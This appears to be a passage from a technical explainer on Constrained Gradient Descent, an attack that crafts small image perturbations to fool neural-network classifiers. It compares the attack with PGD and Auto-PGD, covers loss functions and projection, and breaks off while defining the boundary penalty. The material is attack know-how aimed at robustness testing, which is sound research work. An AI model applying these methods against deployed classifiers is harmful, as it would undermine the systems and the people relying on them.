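# Constrained Gradient Descent: building the perturbation limit into an attack on a neural network

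## What must an evasion attack achieve, and what makes its limit hard?

Constrained Gradient Descent (CGD) is a method for finding small changes to an image that make a neural network misclassify it. Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Gradient Descent*, proposed it as a stronger alternative to existing attacks for testing how well a network withstands tampering. CGD is an evasion attack. In the taxonomy of the US standards institute, NIST (2025), an evasion attack alters the input to a network that has already been trained and deployed, whereas a poisoning attack interferes with the training. The altered input, called an adversarial example, is close to the original by some measure of distance, but the network assigns it a different class. NIST's examples include stop signs that a network misclassified as speed limit signs.

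An evasion attack must make the network choose the wrong class while keeping the perturbation, the change to the input, within a set limit. Without that limit the task would be trivial, because an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Most gradient-based attacks take each step without regard to the limit, then reduce the perturbation to fit it. Constrained Gradient Descent (CGD) instead builds the limit into the quantity it minimises.

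### From pixels to a decision

A classifier receives a colour image as a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). The usual format stores each as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers divide by 255 to get a value between 0 and 1. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of small pictures in ten classes, is 32 by 32 pixels, so its list has 3,072 numbers. We call this list x.

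The network turns x into one raw score per class, the logit Zᵢ for class i. A function called softmax then converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which researchers read as probabilities:

Pᵢ = exp(Zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ)

The network picks the class with the highest value. Suppose three classes get the logits 3.0, 2.5 and −1.0. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.62, 0.37 and 0.01, so the network picks the first class. The largest logit always yields the largest probability, so an attacker can determine the decision from the logits alone. Here, raising the second logit by slightly more than 0.5 would change the decision to the second class.

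A loss function summarizes the network's performance on an image as one number. The most common choice for classifiers is cross-entropy, which for a single image is −log P for the correct class. The loss is near zero when that probability is near 1 and grows without bound as the probability falls towards 0. In the example, the loss is about 0.49 if the first class is correct and about 0.99 if the second is.

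Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce this loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels instead. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input has one entry per channel, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that channel alone became slightly brighter. Brightening a channel raises the loss if its entry is positive, and darkening it raises the loss if the entry is negative. Backpropagation, which training also uses, computes all the entries together with little computation.

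Many tiny changes to an input can add up to a wrong answer. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why using a single linear unit, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs. If the attacker may shift each input by at most ε (epsilon), the most harmful choice is to shift every input by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The output then moves by ε × m × n, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight, so the effect grows with n even though no single input changes by more than ε. For example, if ε is 8/255 (eight brightness levels) and the average weight size is 0.01, the output moves by about 0.96 with 3,072 inputs and by about 47 with the 150,528 inputs of a 224 by 224 colour image.

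Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common designs behave linearly enough for the same approach to work on them. Their fast gradient sign method takes one step, shifting every channel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. With ε = 0.25 on images of handwritten digits, it drove one network's error rate to 89.4%. That limit is large, though the digits are almost pure black and white and people can still read them. A single step is crude because the gradient describes how the loss changes only near the current image. Projected gradient descent (PGD) and other stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient at each.

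### What the attacker knows and wants

A threat model describes the attacker that a test assumes. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) define theirs by the attacker's goal, what changes the attacker can make, and what the attacker knows about the model.

White-box attackers know the network's architecture and weights, so they can compute gradients, while black-box attackers see only its inputs and outputs. CGD is a white-box attack. Mucsányi and colleagues doubt that such an attacker is realistic when the target is a deployed system, because anyone with that much access could just overwrite the prediction. This objection is weaker when the attack is used for testing, where the aim is to find the worst that could happen. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) still treats white-box access as the most challenging scenario and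 the focus of rigorous evaluation. Keeping the architecture and weights secret also protects a network less than it seems to. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) pointed to earlier work in which attackers with only black-box access trained a substitute network, attacked it, and used the results against the real one.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the network outputs any class other than the correct one. A targeted attack, which Lin and colleagues mainly study, is harder because it must produce one chosen wrong class. The difficulty depends a good deal on the target. Carlini and Wagner reported results for a random wrong class, the easiest one and the hardest one, and a targeted success rate means little unless the reader knows how the target was chosen.

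### Measuring the perturbation

Write x′ for the altered image and δ = x′ − x for the perturbation. Three distances are common in work on images:

- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single channel, max |δᵢ|.
- ℓ2 is ordinary straight-line distance, √(Σ δᵢ²).
- ℓ1 is the sum of all the changes, Σ |δᵢ|.

They can disagree about which of two perturbations is the larger. The figures below are for a CIFAR-10 image.

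| Perturbation | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every channel shifts by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 |
| One channel goes from 0 to 1, the rest stay | 1 | 1 | 1 |

By ℓ2 and ℓ1 the single altered channel is the smaller change. By ℓ∞ it is about 32 times the larger.

The symbol ε stands for the largest distance a test allows. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, observe that most studies use ℓ∞ because it admits the widest range of perturbations for a given ε. Any perturbation whose ℓ1 or ℓ2 size is at most ε also changes each channel by at most ε, but the reverse is not always true.

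None of these distances matches human perception very well. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that moving a whole picture sideways by one pixel is hard to notice but produces a large distance, because brightness changes sharply at the edges of objects. Faint noise on a smooth surface can be easy to see even though its distance is small. Carlini and Wagner conceded that no distance measures perceptual similarity perfectly. A fixed ε is justified more because it makes attacks comparable, since two attacks on the same network with the same ε are allowed the same maximum change to the input.

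### The permitted set

A targeted attack with target class t can now be stated exactly. Find an x′ such that

1. Zₜ(x′) > Zᵢ(x′) for every other class i, and
2. x′ lies in the permitted set, meaning that it satisfies every limit on the attack.

The first condition is either true or false, so it has no useful gradient. Attackers therefore substitute a smooth loss. A targeted attack minimises the loss computed as if t were the correct label, and an untargeted attack maximises the loss for the true label y. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) formulates the untargeted version as maximising L(x + δ, y) over all δ in a set S of allowed perturbations, and most later work has adopted this form. For a deep network, this problem has many local peaks, and a gradient search is not guaranteed to find the highest.

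With an ℓ∞ limit the permitted set has a simple shape. "No channel changes by more than ε" is a separate condition for each channel, xᵢ − ε ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ xᵢ + ε. A valid image also needs 0 ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ 1. Both hold exactly when

max(xᵢ − ε, 0) ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ min(xᵢ + ε, 1).

So each channel has one interval of allowed values, which depends only on the original image and ε and stays the same throughout the attack. For a channel at 0.99 with ε = 8/255 (about 0.031), the distance limit alone would allow values from about 0.959 to 1.021. Pixel values cannot exceed 1, so the interval runs from about 0.959 to 1. It is about 0.041 wide, compared with 0.063 for a mid-grey channel.

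Together the intervals form a box with one dimension per channel, so changing one channel doesn't affect how much another can change. An ℓ2 limit applies to the combined change across all channels, so a large change in one leaves less room for changes in the rest. Limits outside image classification can be more complicated. For example, malware must still work after the attacker edits it.

The box is simple but too large to search exhaustively. A channel stored as 128 may take any of the 17 whole values from 120 to 136. If every channel of a CIFAR-10 image had 17 possible values, the number of permitted variants would have about 3,780 digits. An attacker needs the gradient to search among them, but the gradient of a classification loss carries no information about where the box ends, so following it may well lead outside the box.

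### A hard limit on the result, a penalty during the search

A hard limit applies only to the final adversarial example. The attack fails if any channel of that example lies outside its interval, even by a thousandth. The images that the search passes through on the way may exceed the limit.

In their experiments, Lin and colleagues applied the condition literally. At each step they copied the current image, rounded the copy to whole brightness levels, clipped it to the intervals and had the network classify it. They counted the attack as a success only if the network assigned the copy to the target class. They rounded the copy because some attacks, including PGD, could produce images that fooled the network with fractional values but not in 8-bit format.

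A penalty works on the search. It is a term in the loss that grows as the image moves outside the permitted set, so that leaving the set has a price, which the search can pay if the gain in misclassification is worth it. Consider one channel with upper bound u, and suppose that every unit of extra brightness lowers the classification loss by one unit. Let the overrun, the amount by which x′ exceeds u, cost c times its square. For x′ above u, the search then minimises

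−x′ + c(x′ − u)²,

and the minimum lies at x′ = u + 1/(2c). With c = 10 the channel settles 0.05 beyond its bound. A larger c brings it closer, but no finite c brings it all the way back. In a case like this an attack that relies on a penalty still needs a final correction, such as clipping, to meet a hard limit, and the wrong class may lose its lead in the correction.

The penalty idea goes back to the first work on adversarial examples for deep networks. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, set no ε at all. They looked for the smallest perturbation that would make the network output a chosen wrong class. In Carlini and Wagner's restatement, the original problem was to minimise the squared ℓ2 distance subject to two hard conditions, that the network outputs class t and that every channel stays between 0 and 1. Because the condition on the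 class made this very hard to solve, Szegedy and colleagues moved it into the loss:

minimise c · ‖x′ − x‖² + L(x′, t), with every channel of x′ in [0, 1].

They solved this with box-constrained L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that estimates the curvature of the loss from successive gradients and keeps each variable between given bounds. They had to repeat the search with different values of c to find the one that gave the closest adversarial example. The method enforced the pixel range as a hard limit but only penalised distance, weighing it against misclassification.

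This distance term pulls the image back towards the original even when it has hardly moved. CGD instead penalises the image only when it goes outside the permitted set. This suits a test with a fixed ε, where an attacker gains nothing by using less than the full allowance. Lin and colleagues cite the work of Szegedy's group as evidence that an attack can learn to reduce its distance through the loss, and they apply the idea to a fixed limit.

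In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues made distance the hard condition instead. They fixed a maximum distance, followed the gradient, and whenever a point went too far, moved it back onto the boundary of the permitted region. They argued that the attacker should use the whole allowance to cause a confident mistake, because an example that barely crosses the decision boundary stops working as soon as the defender shifts the threshold a little. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer* (2018) adds that confident mistakes are also more likely to fool a second model. Neither consideration matters much for a white-box test at a fixed ε, where the wrong class only needs to score slightly higher than the correct one.

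### Scoring attacks and defences

The success rate of an attack is the share of test images for which it finds an example that meets both demands. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after the attack. Suppose a network gets 850 of 1,000 images right and an untargeted attack overturns 300 of them. Robust accuracy is then 55%. The success rate is 45% if it includes the 150 images that were wrong from the start, as Lin and colleagues' definition implies, and about 35% if researchers count only the 850. The success rate of a targeted attack can't be converted to robust accuracy this simply, because an attack that fails to make the network label an image a truck may still make it label the image a ship.

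Both numbers depend on the attack as well as the network. Carlini and Wagner point out that an attack can establish only an upper bound on robustness. Finding an adversarial example proves that the network is vulnerable at that image, but failing to find one may only mean that the search was poor. A better attack can therefore lower a network's measured robust accuracy even if the network hasn't changed.

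The usual way to raise robust accuracy is adversarial training, which means training the network on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues describe it as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the perturbation in S that maximises the loss, and the outer one is to adjust the weights to make that worst-case loss small. Goodfellow and colleagues had already found that a simple version cut the error on their one-step adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained on random noise of the same maximum size instead, the error stayed between 86% and 91%, so the benefit came from the direction of the perturbations rather than from exposure to altered images.

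Adversarial training was still the most common defence in 2025, according to You and Lee. They also describe a failure in which a network trained only on one-step examples, which take little compute to make, comes to resist those examples while its resistance to PGD collapses. Lin and colleagues tested CGD on adversarially trained networks. Undefended networks would have been a poor test, because the attacks that Carlini and Wagner published in 2016, which had no fixed ε limit, already succeeded against them every time.

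## How do projected attacks keep to the limit, and what does projection cost?

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes a step along the gradient, then moves the image back into the permitted set before it computes the next gradient. In the untargeted form that Mądry and colleagues use for an ℓ∞ limit, one iteration is

xᵏ⁺¹ = clip(xᵏ + α · sign(∇L(xᵏ, y))),

where xᵏ is the image after k steps and y is the correct class. A targeted attack uses the loss for the target class and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

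The sign function reduces each entry of the gradient ∇L to +1, −1 or 0. This keeps the direction in which each channel should move but discards how strongly the loss depends on that channel. The step size α sets the distance, which is the same for every channel. Clipping then performs the projection by replacing any value outside its permitted interval with the nearest end of that interval.

If a channel's original value is 0.5 and ε is 8/255, its interval runs from about 0.469 to 0.531. Lin and colleagues give PGD's default settings as 40 iterations with a step size of 0.01. While the gradient entry stays positive, the first three steps move the channel to 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53. The fourth would move it to 0.54, but clipping sets it to 0.531, where it stays for the other 36 iterations unless the entry's sign changes.

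Mądry and colleagues start each run at a random point in the box, so that repeated runs on one image explore different parts of it. The steps must then be large or numerous enough to cross an interval up to 2ε wide. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, point out that twelve steps of ε/6 in the same direction are enough from any starting point. When they used PGD for adversarial training, taking more than twelve steps made the network little or no more robust.

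PGD returns the image to the permitted set by the end of every iteration, although the name Constrained Gradient Descent (CGD) may suggest that PGD is unconstrained. Only the loss in PGD is unconstrained, because it lacks the term for the limit that CGD's loss includes.

### Why the step uses only signs

Sign steps follow from the argument that Goodfellow and colleagues made for a linear unit, with the gradient g in place of the weights. A small change v to the image changes the loss by about Σ gᵢvᵢ. If each channel can change by at most α per step, the sign step makes this sum as large as possible, at α Σ|gᵢ|. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024), a paper on training algorithms, uses the same result to derive sign steps. *Norm-Constrained Flows and Sign-Based Optimization* (2025) adds that where gᵢ is zero, any change of up to α is equally good.

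For example, with a gradient of (10, 0.5) and α = 0.2, the sign step is (0.2, 0.2) and raises the loss by an estimated 2.1. A step proportional to the gradient, scaled so that its largest entry is also 0.2, is (0.2, 0.01) and raises the loss by an estimated 2.005. The proportional step is better under an ℓ2 limit, but under an ℓ∞ limit an attacker gains nothing by changing a channel less than the limit allows.

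This linear estimate ignores curvature. *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (Balles, Pedregosa and Le Roux, 2020) accounts for it with a constant L that bounds how fast the gradient can change. The best step under ℓ∞ still follows the signs of the gradient, but its length is Σ|gᵢ| / L, so it shrinks as the gradient gets smaller near an optimum. PGD uses the same direction with a fixed step length.

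Balles and colleagues also found that two conditions favour sign steps over ordinary gradient steps. Each variable's slope should depend mainly on that variable, and the curvature should be much greater in a few directions than on average. Both conditions are common in training deep networks, but the variables there are the network's weights, so the finding supports sign steps on pixels only by analogy.

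### What clipping gets right

For per-pixel limits, projection is exact, because setting each channel to the nearest value in its own interval gives the nearest permitted image. This takes two comparisons per channel, or about 6,000 for a CIFAR-10 image, which is negligible compared with computing a gradient.

Even after clipping, a sign step is the best step by the linear estimate among those that move no channel by more than α and keep every channel in its interval. This is because the estimate improves most when each channel moves in the direction of its sign until it has gone a distance α or reached its bound, whichever comes first, as it does in a clipped sign step.

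Where can a projected search come to rest? Consider first the version with ordinary gradient steps, xᵏ⁺¹ = clip(xᵏ + ηg), where η is the step size. The image stops moving only if every channel meets one of these conditions:

- It is strictly inside its interval and its gradient entry is zero.
- It is at its upper bound and the entry is positive or zero.
- It is at its lower bound and the entry is negative or zero.

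These are the first-order conditions for a constrained maximum, known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. They mean that, according to the linear estimate, no small permitted change would raise the loss. If the loss is smooth and η is below 2/L (with L now measured in straight-line distance), no step lowers the loss and the steps shrink toward zero, so the search approaches points that meet these conditions. The limit therefore affects the outcome, even though the gradient contains no information about it. Many networks have kinks where the gradient jumps, so for them this result is only a guide.

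Haldar and Song (2023), in *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack*, describe the same process with infinitely small steps. The image follows the gradient until a channel reaches its bound. That channel then stays fixed while the others keep moving, and the loss never falls. In their equation the channel stays at its bound permanently, whereas with clipping it moves back inside once the gradient points that way. They also note that the motion can stop at a saddle point, which is a maximum in some directions and a minimum in others.

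Wang and colleagues turned the first-order conditions into a number that researchers can monitor during an attack. With δᵢ for the current change to channel i, it equals

c = Σᵢ (ε|gᵢ| − δᵢgᵢ).

No term can be negative, and a term is zero only if the gradient entry is zero or the channel has moved the full ε in the direction of the entry's sign. The formula accounts for the distance limit but not the 0-to-1 pixel range.

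To test whether c tracks an attack's strength, they trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD and then attacked it the same way. They sorted the resulting examples into 20 groups with c between 0 and 0.1. The closer c was to zero, the lower the network's accuracy and the higher its loss. In 20 individual runs, c also fell steadily towards zero as PGD proceeded. So PGD can come close to meeting the first-order conditions, but c only measures how close a search is to converging locally, and a higher maximum may exist elsewhere in the box.

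### A two-pixel case

PGD as people actually run it uses sign steps of constant length, and these need not come to rest at all. Suppose an image has two pixels, whose changes a and b must each stay between −1 and 1, and the attacker wants to maximise

10a − (b − 0.25)².

The best permitted point is (1, 0.25), with a value of 10. The slope for a is always 10. The slope for b is 0.5 − 2b, which is positive when b is below 0.25 and negative when b is above it. The search below starts at (0, 0) and takes sign steps of 0.2.

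| Step | a | b | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.9975 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.9775 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 5.9975 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 7.9775 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 9.9975 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.4 | 9.9775 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.2 | 9.9975 |

From step 5 onwards, a stays at its bound and b alternates between 0.2 and 0.4. Wang and colleagues' measure is 0.08 at one of these points and 0.42 at the other, but zero at the optimum. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) makes the same connection for a single pixel, noting that if PGD has had enough steps to reach the bound and the first-order condition still fails, its steps can't all have pointed the same way.

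This failure comes from using only the sign of the slope, not from projection. The sign discards the slope's size, so pixel b moves by 0.2 even when it is only 0.05 from its best value. It never comes near its bound and would alternate in the same way if there were no limit. Clipping's only effect is to hold pixel a still, so that the whole image repeats. Ordinary gradient steps with η = 0.2 and the same clipping work well here. Pixel a reaches its bound at once, while b moves to 0.1, 0.16 and 0.196, and its distance from 0.25 shrinks by 40% at every step.

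The missing limit does cause trouble if the attacker uses the step length from Balles and colleagues. That rule works without limits, but it can fail when it counts slopes the search can no longer use. Pixel a can gain nothing more at its bound, but its slope of 10 still counts towards the length. In this example L is 2, so the steps would be longer than 5 and b would jump between −1 and 1.

The alternation leaves PGD only 0.0025 short of the maximum in this case. Such a shortfall would make an attack fail only if the wrong class's largest possible lead were similarly small.

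### Auto-PGD: a step size that adapts

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified three weaknesses in PGD. Its step size is fixed, it proceeds the same way however many iterations it is given, and it doesn't react to whether the loss is still rising. Their remedy, Auto-PGD, requires the user to choose only the number of iterations.

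Each iteration begins with an ordinary PGD step of the current size η, including the clipping, which gives a provisional image zᵏ⁺¹. Auto-PGD then mixes this movement with the previous one and clips again:

xᵏ⁺¹ = clip(xᵏ + 0.75(zᵏ⁺¹ − xᵏ) + 0.25(xᵏ − xᵏ⁻¹)).

The last term is momentum. When a channel keeps moving in the same direction, the two parts reinforce each other, and when it reverses, they partly cancel. The first iteration has no earlier movement, so it is a plain PGD step.

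The step size η starts at 2ε, the full width of an interval, so the first step sends every channel with a non-zero gradient entry to one of its bounds. Auto-PGD decides at checkpoints whether to halve η. The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the iterations, and each later gap is shorter than the last by 3% of the total, down to a minimum of 6%. In a run of 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If Auto-PGD halved η at every checkpoint up to 93, η would end at ε/64.

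Either of two conditions triggers a halving:

1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The last checkpoint left the step size unchanged, and the best loss so far hasn't improved since then.

A search that alternates between two images, as in the two-pixel case, raises the loss on only half its steps, so it meets condition 1. A search that cycles through four images, with three rises in loss and one fall, would not meet condition 1, because exactly 75% of its steps raise the loss. It would still meet condition 2, because it never improves on its best value.

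After halving the step, Auto-PGD continues from the best image found so far. Croce and Hein reason that a smaller step makes the search more local, so it should take place around the best candidate. In the two-pixel case, two halvings would be enough even without momentum, because a step of 0.05 moves b from 0.2 to exactly 0.25, where its slope is zero.

Croce and Hein tested this on 43 networks designed to resist ℓ∞ attacks. They compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD, using step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum. Every attack ran for 100 iterations with five restarts. With cross-entropy as the loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. Average robust accuracy was 54.00% under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under PGD with momentum and a step of ε/4, the version that most often did best. Both attacks used the same momentum and clipped the image, so the 0.84-point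 difference comes from how Auto-PGD controls the step size and returns to the best image. PGD therefore misses some adversarial examples for reasons unrelated to projection.

The gap was even smaller on many networks. For the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained, robust accuracy was 44.83% under plain PGD with a step of ε/4 and 44.56% under Auto-PGD. For the Carmon2019 network, the figures were 61.86% and 61.47%.

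Auto-PGD did clearly worse on a few defences. One network kept 62.03% robust accuracy under Auto-PGD but only 57.31% under plain PGD with a very large step of 2ε. Croce and Hein suspect that such defences distort the loss so much that following the gradient closely is a poor strategy, and that very large steps then act as a kind of informed random search. On another network, all seven attacks left robust accuracy at 78.94% because the gradient of cross-entropy was zero in almost every channel. Where the gradient is zero, its sign is zero too, so neither the step size nor the projection makes any difference. A loss computed from the logits lowered robust accuracy to about 40%.

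### Stopping when the search repeats itself

*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) saves computing time by detecting when PGD has entered a cycle. In plain PGD, the next image depends only on the current one. If the attack returns to an earlier image without having succeeded, it will repeat the same sequence, so more iterations can't help. The method computes a hash, a short numerical fingerprint, of every perturbation and stops when one recurs. This doesn't work for Auto-PGD, because its momentum and changing step size can lead from the same image to a different next one.

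They tested 12 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of defended models, with a step of ε/4 and up to 1,000 iterations per image. PGD with early stopping gave the same robust accuracy as standard PGD on all 12 networks and used between 1.7% and 96% fewer iterations. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the savings ranged from 42% to 92% across five networks. Two of the four networks for CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, saved less than 2%, because most of the images that withstood the attack produced no cycle within 1,000 iterations.

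Almost all the saved iterations come from images that PGD can't turn into adversarial examples. When PGD succeeded, it took a median of two or three iterations on every network. On Carmon2019, failed attacks ran for a median of 442 iterations before repeating or reaching the iteration limit, and the total for the test set fell from 6.2 million to 3.4 million.

Doldo and colleagues explain the simplest cycles as attempts to reach a maximum outside the box. The gradient points outwards, clipping returns the image to the boundary, and the image alternates between two points on either side of the best one it can reach. In one of their examples, a two-image cycle on Carmon2019, the cosine similarity between successive sign vectors was about 0.7, which means that about 15% of the channels reversed direction at each step. The other 85% stepped the same way each time yet returned to the same values,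 so they must have been at their bounds. Clipping therefore cancelled the step in roughly 2,600 of the 3,072 channels, while some 460 moved back and forth.

The main harm from cycling seems to be wasted computation, not missed adversarial examples. In a further test on seven CIFAR networks, Doldo and colleagues let PGD jump to a new random starting point whenever it detected a cycle, within a total of 500 iterations. This lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 points compared with stopping when a cycle was detected.

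They also claim that PGD is often a stronger attack than Auto-PGD, but their figures for Auto-PGD are doubtful. They report that Carmon2019 kept 69.35% robust accuracy under Auto-PGD, nearly eight points more than Croce and Hein found with the same loss and, apparently, a smaller budget. Their figure for PGD, 62.01%, is close to Croce and Hein's. It is more likely that they ran Auto-PGD incorrectly than that it is really weaker. This doesn't affect the result on early stopping, which follows from how PGD works.

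### Local optima on the boundary

Lin and colleagues object that PGD's loss doesn't account for clipping, so its gradients may push the image out of the box while successful perturbations inside it lie in other directions. The objection matters little for a single small step under ℓ∞, because the clipped sign step is already the best permitted step according to the linear estimate. It matters more for where the search ends up after many steps.

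A limit can create local maxima that the loss doesn't otherwise have. Suppose one pixel's change a must stay between −1 and 1 and the attacker maximises a² + 0.5a. This function has no maximum without the limit, but the limit makes both ends of the interval local maxima. The value is 0.5 at −1 and 1.5 at 1, with a valley between them at −0.25. A search that starts at −0.4 moves left and stays at −1. A random start leads to the better end 62.5% of the time, so a few restarts would probably find it. With many pixels, a valley may run across the box of allowed changes and end just outside it. A search allowed to leave the box could go round the end, but PGD can't.

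Experiments by Mądry and colleagues suggest that there are many of these local maxima, but that they usually have similar losses. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images, until the loss levelled off. The final losses for each image clustered tightly, without extreme outliers. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the box, and the loss dipped along the line between them. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much better maxima, though they accepted that isolated higher ones could exist. But every search used PGD, so the experiment could not reveal maxima that PGD regularly misses.

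## How does Constrained Gradient Descent put the limit into its loss?

CGD minimises a weighted sum of two terms. The classification term is zero when the target class has the highest logit, and the boundary term is zero when the image lies in the permitted set. The sum is therefore zero only when an image meets both conditions of a targeted attack.

Lin and colleagues devised a new loss for the classification term. Any gradient attack can use this loss, regardless of how the attack handles the perturbation limit, and they also ran it inside Auto-PGD.

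### Losses built from logits

A weighted sum is easiest to balance when the slope of each term stays roughly constant during the search. Carlini and Wagner tried seven classification losses in a sum that weighed distance against misclassification, and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst, which was cross-entropy. For a loss based on softmax probabilities, the average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, so a weight large enough to start the search was far too large by the end. The target's logit, by contrast, changed almost linearly along the line between the two images.

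The loss they found most effective, now known as the Carlini-Wagner loss, is the gap between the highest rival logit and the target's:

L_CW = maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ − Zₜ.

In their version, the loss stops at zero once the target class has the highest score, whereas the form that Lin and colleagues give continues into negative values.

Croce and Hein objected that this loss depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying every logit by 10 leaves every decision unchanged but makes the loss ten times larger. Scale can also make the gradient of cross-entropy vanish. On one CIFAR-10 network with this problem, dividing the logits by a constant was enough to give a much more accurate estimate of robustness. Their Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR) cancels the scale by dividing one difference of logits by another. The attacker maximises the targeted version,

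L_DLR = (Zₜ − Z_y) / (Z₍₁₎ − ½Z₍₃₎ − ½Z₍₄₎),

where y is the correct class and Z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th largest logit.

The minimal difference loss of Lin and colleagues adds up the amounts by which other classes exceed the target:

L_cls = Σᵢ max(Zᵢ + 10⁻¹⁵ − Zₜ, 0).

A class that scores below the target adds nothing to the loss. The tiny constant, 10⁻¹⁵, keeps the loss above zero when another class ties exactly with the target. In single precision, the usual number format for neural networks, adding 10⁻¹⁵ to a logit of ordinary size has no effect, but exact ties are too rare for this to matter much.

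Suppose the target class has a logit of 2.0 and classes A, B and C have logits of 3.0, 2.9 and 1.0, where A is the correct class. The table shows each loss's value and its slope with respect to each logit. Minimising a loss lowers the logits with positive slopes and raises those with negative slopes. The table reverses the sign of DLR so that lower is better for all four losses.

| Loss | Value | Target (2.0) | A (3.0) | B (2.9) | C (1.0) |
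|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy for the target | 1.88 | −0.85 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 1.0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| DLR, sign reversed | 0.67 | −0.44 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Minimal difference | 1.9 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The Carlini-Wagner loss pushes down only A, although B's score is almost as far above the target's. DLR also ignores B, and it partly acts on C, which doesn't affect the decision. DLR's numerator compares the target only with the correct class, so it can become positive while a third class still has the highest score. The minimal difference loss pushes down both A and B but not C.

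Lin and colleagues present their loss as new because it uses the logits of all classes instead of a subset. But cross-entropy also uses all of them, and in this example it pushes down A and B by similar amounts. When Lin and colleagues ran Auto-PGD with the three older losses, Carlini-Wagner did best on six of the seven CIFAR-10 networks and on ImageNet, so a loss's strength must depend on more than pushing down several rivals at once.

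Unlike cross-entropy, the minimal difference loss also ignores classes that are already behind the target, and it is flat once the target leads. Its slope on the target's logit equals the number of classes still ahead, which can be as many as 9 on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet. The size of this slope doesn't affect Auto-PGD, which uses only the signs of the gradient. But it does affect the balance between the classification and boundary terms in CGD, because the classification term weakens as more classes fall behind the target.

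Lin and colleagues abbreviate their loss to MD. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020), an unrelated paper, uses the same letters for its Margin Decomposition attack. That attack splits a margin loss similar to the Carlini-Wagner loss into its two logits, attacks them alternately with restarts, and then attacks the full loss.

### When the leading class keeps changing

Lin and colleagues introduced the new loss because they had seen attacks fail while the network's prediction alternated between two classes other than the target. In the example they plot, the target was class 7 of CIFAR-10 (horses). The prediction alternated between classes 8 and 9 (ships and trucks) during the last 40 of 100 iterations, and the attack never succeeded.

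This can happen with the logits above. Suppose that a step against the leading class lowers its logit by 0.2 but raises the other rival's by 0.2, because the two classes respond to the same pixels in opposite ways. The first step takes A from 3.0 to 2.8 and B from 2.9 to 3.1. B now leads, so the next step pushes B down to 2.9 and A back up to 3.0. Both logits are back where they started, so any progress must come from the steps' effect on the target's own logit.

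The gradient of the minimal difference loss is the sum of the two gradients that the Carlini-Wagner loss alternates between. The opposing parts of those gradients cancel within a single step, and what remains raises the target's logit. When both rival classes respond to the same pixels in the same way, the sum lowers both of their logits.

To measure how common the problem is, Lin and colleagues attacked 512 CIFAR-10 images with randomly chosen targets. They used two adversarially trained networks, DSL+20 and WRK20, and 320 values of ε from 0.1/255 to 32/255. For each attack, they counted how often the prediction switched to each class before the attack succeeded or ran out of iterations, and recorded the highest count.

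With the Carlini-Wagner loss, 226 of the 512 images (44%) on DSL+20 and 265 (52%) on WRK20 switched to the same class at least ten times at some value of ε. These figures overstate how common this repeated switching is at any one limit, because an image counts if it switched this often at just one of the 320 values. Many switches also don't mean that the attack failed, since it may have succeeded on the next one.

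The comparison between losses at each ε is better evidence. The minimal difference loss reduced switching significantly at 203 of the 320 values on DSL+20 and at 309 on WRK20. Lin and colleagues set the significance level at 0.05/320, about 0.00016, to allow for the number of tests. The counts were lower at every ε from 0.8/255 to 16.3/255 on DSL+20 and from 0.7/255 to 27.3/255 on WRK20. Both ranges include 8/255 and 16/255, the limits used in their main CIFAR-10 experiments. So the loss reduces switching, as intended, but the test doesn't measure how many failed attacks switching had caused.

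### A penalty for every channel outside its interval

Write lᵢ and uᵢ for the lower and upper bounds of a channel's permitted interval. The channel's overrun is how far its value lies outside, in either direction:

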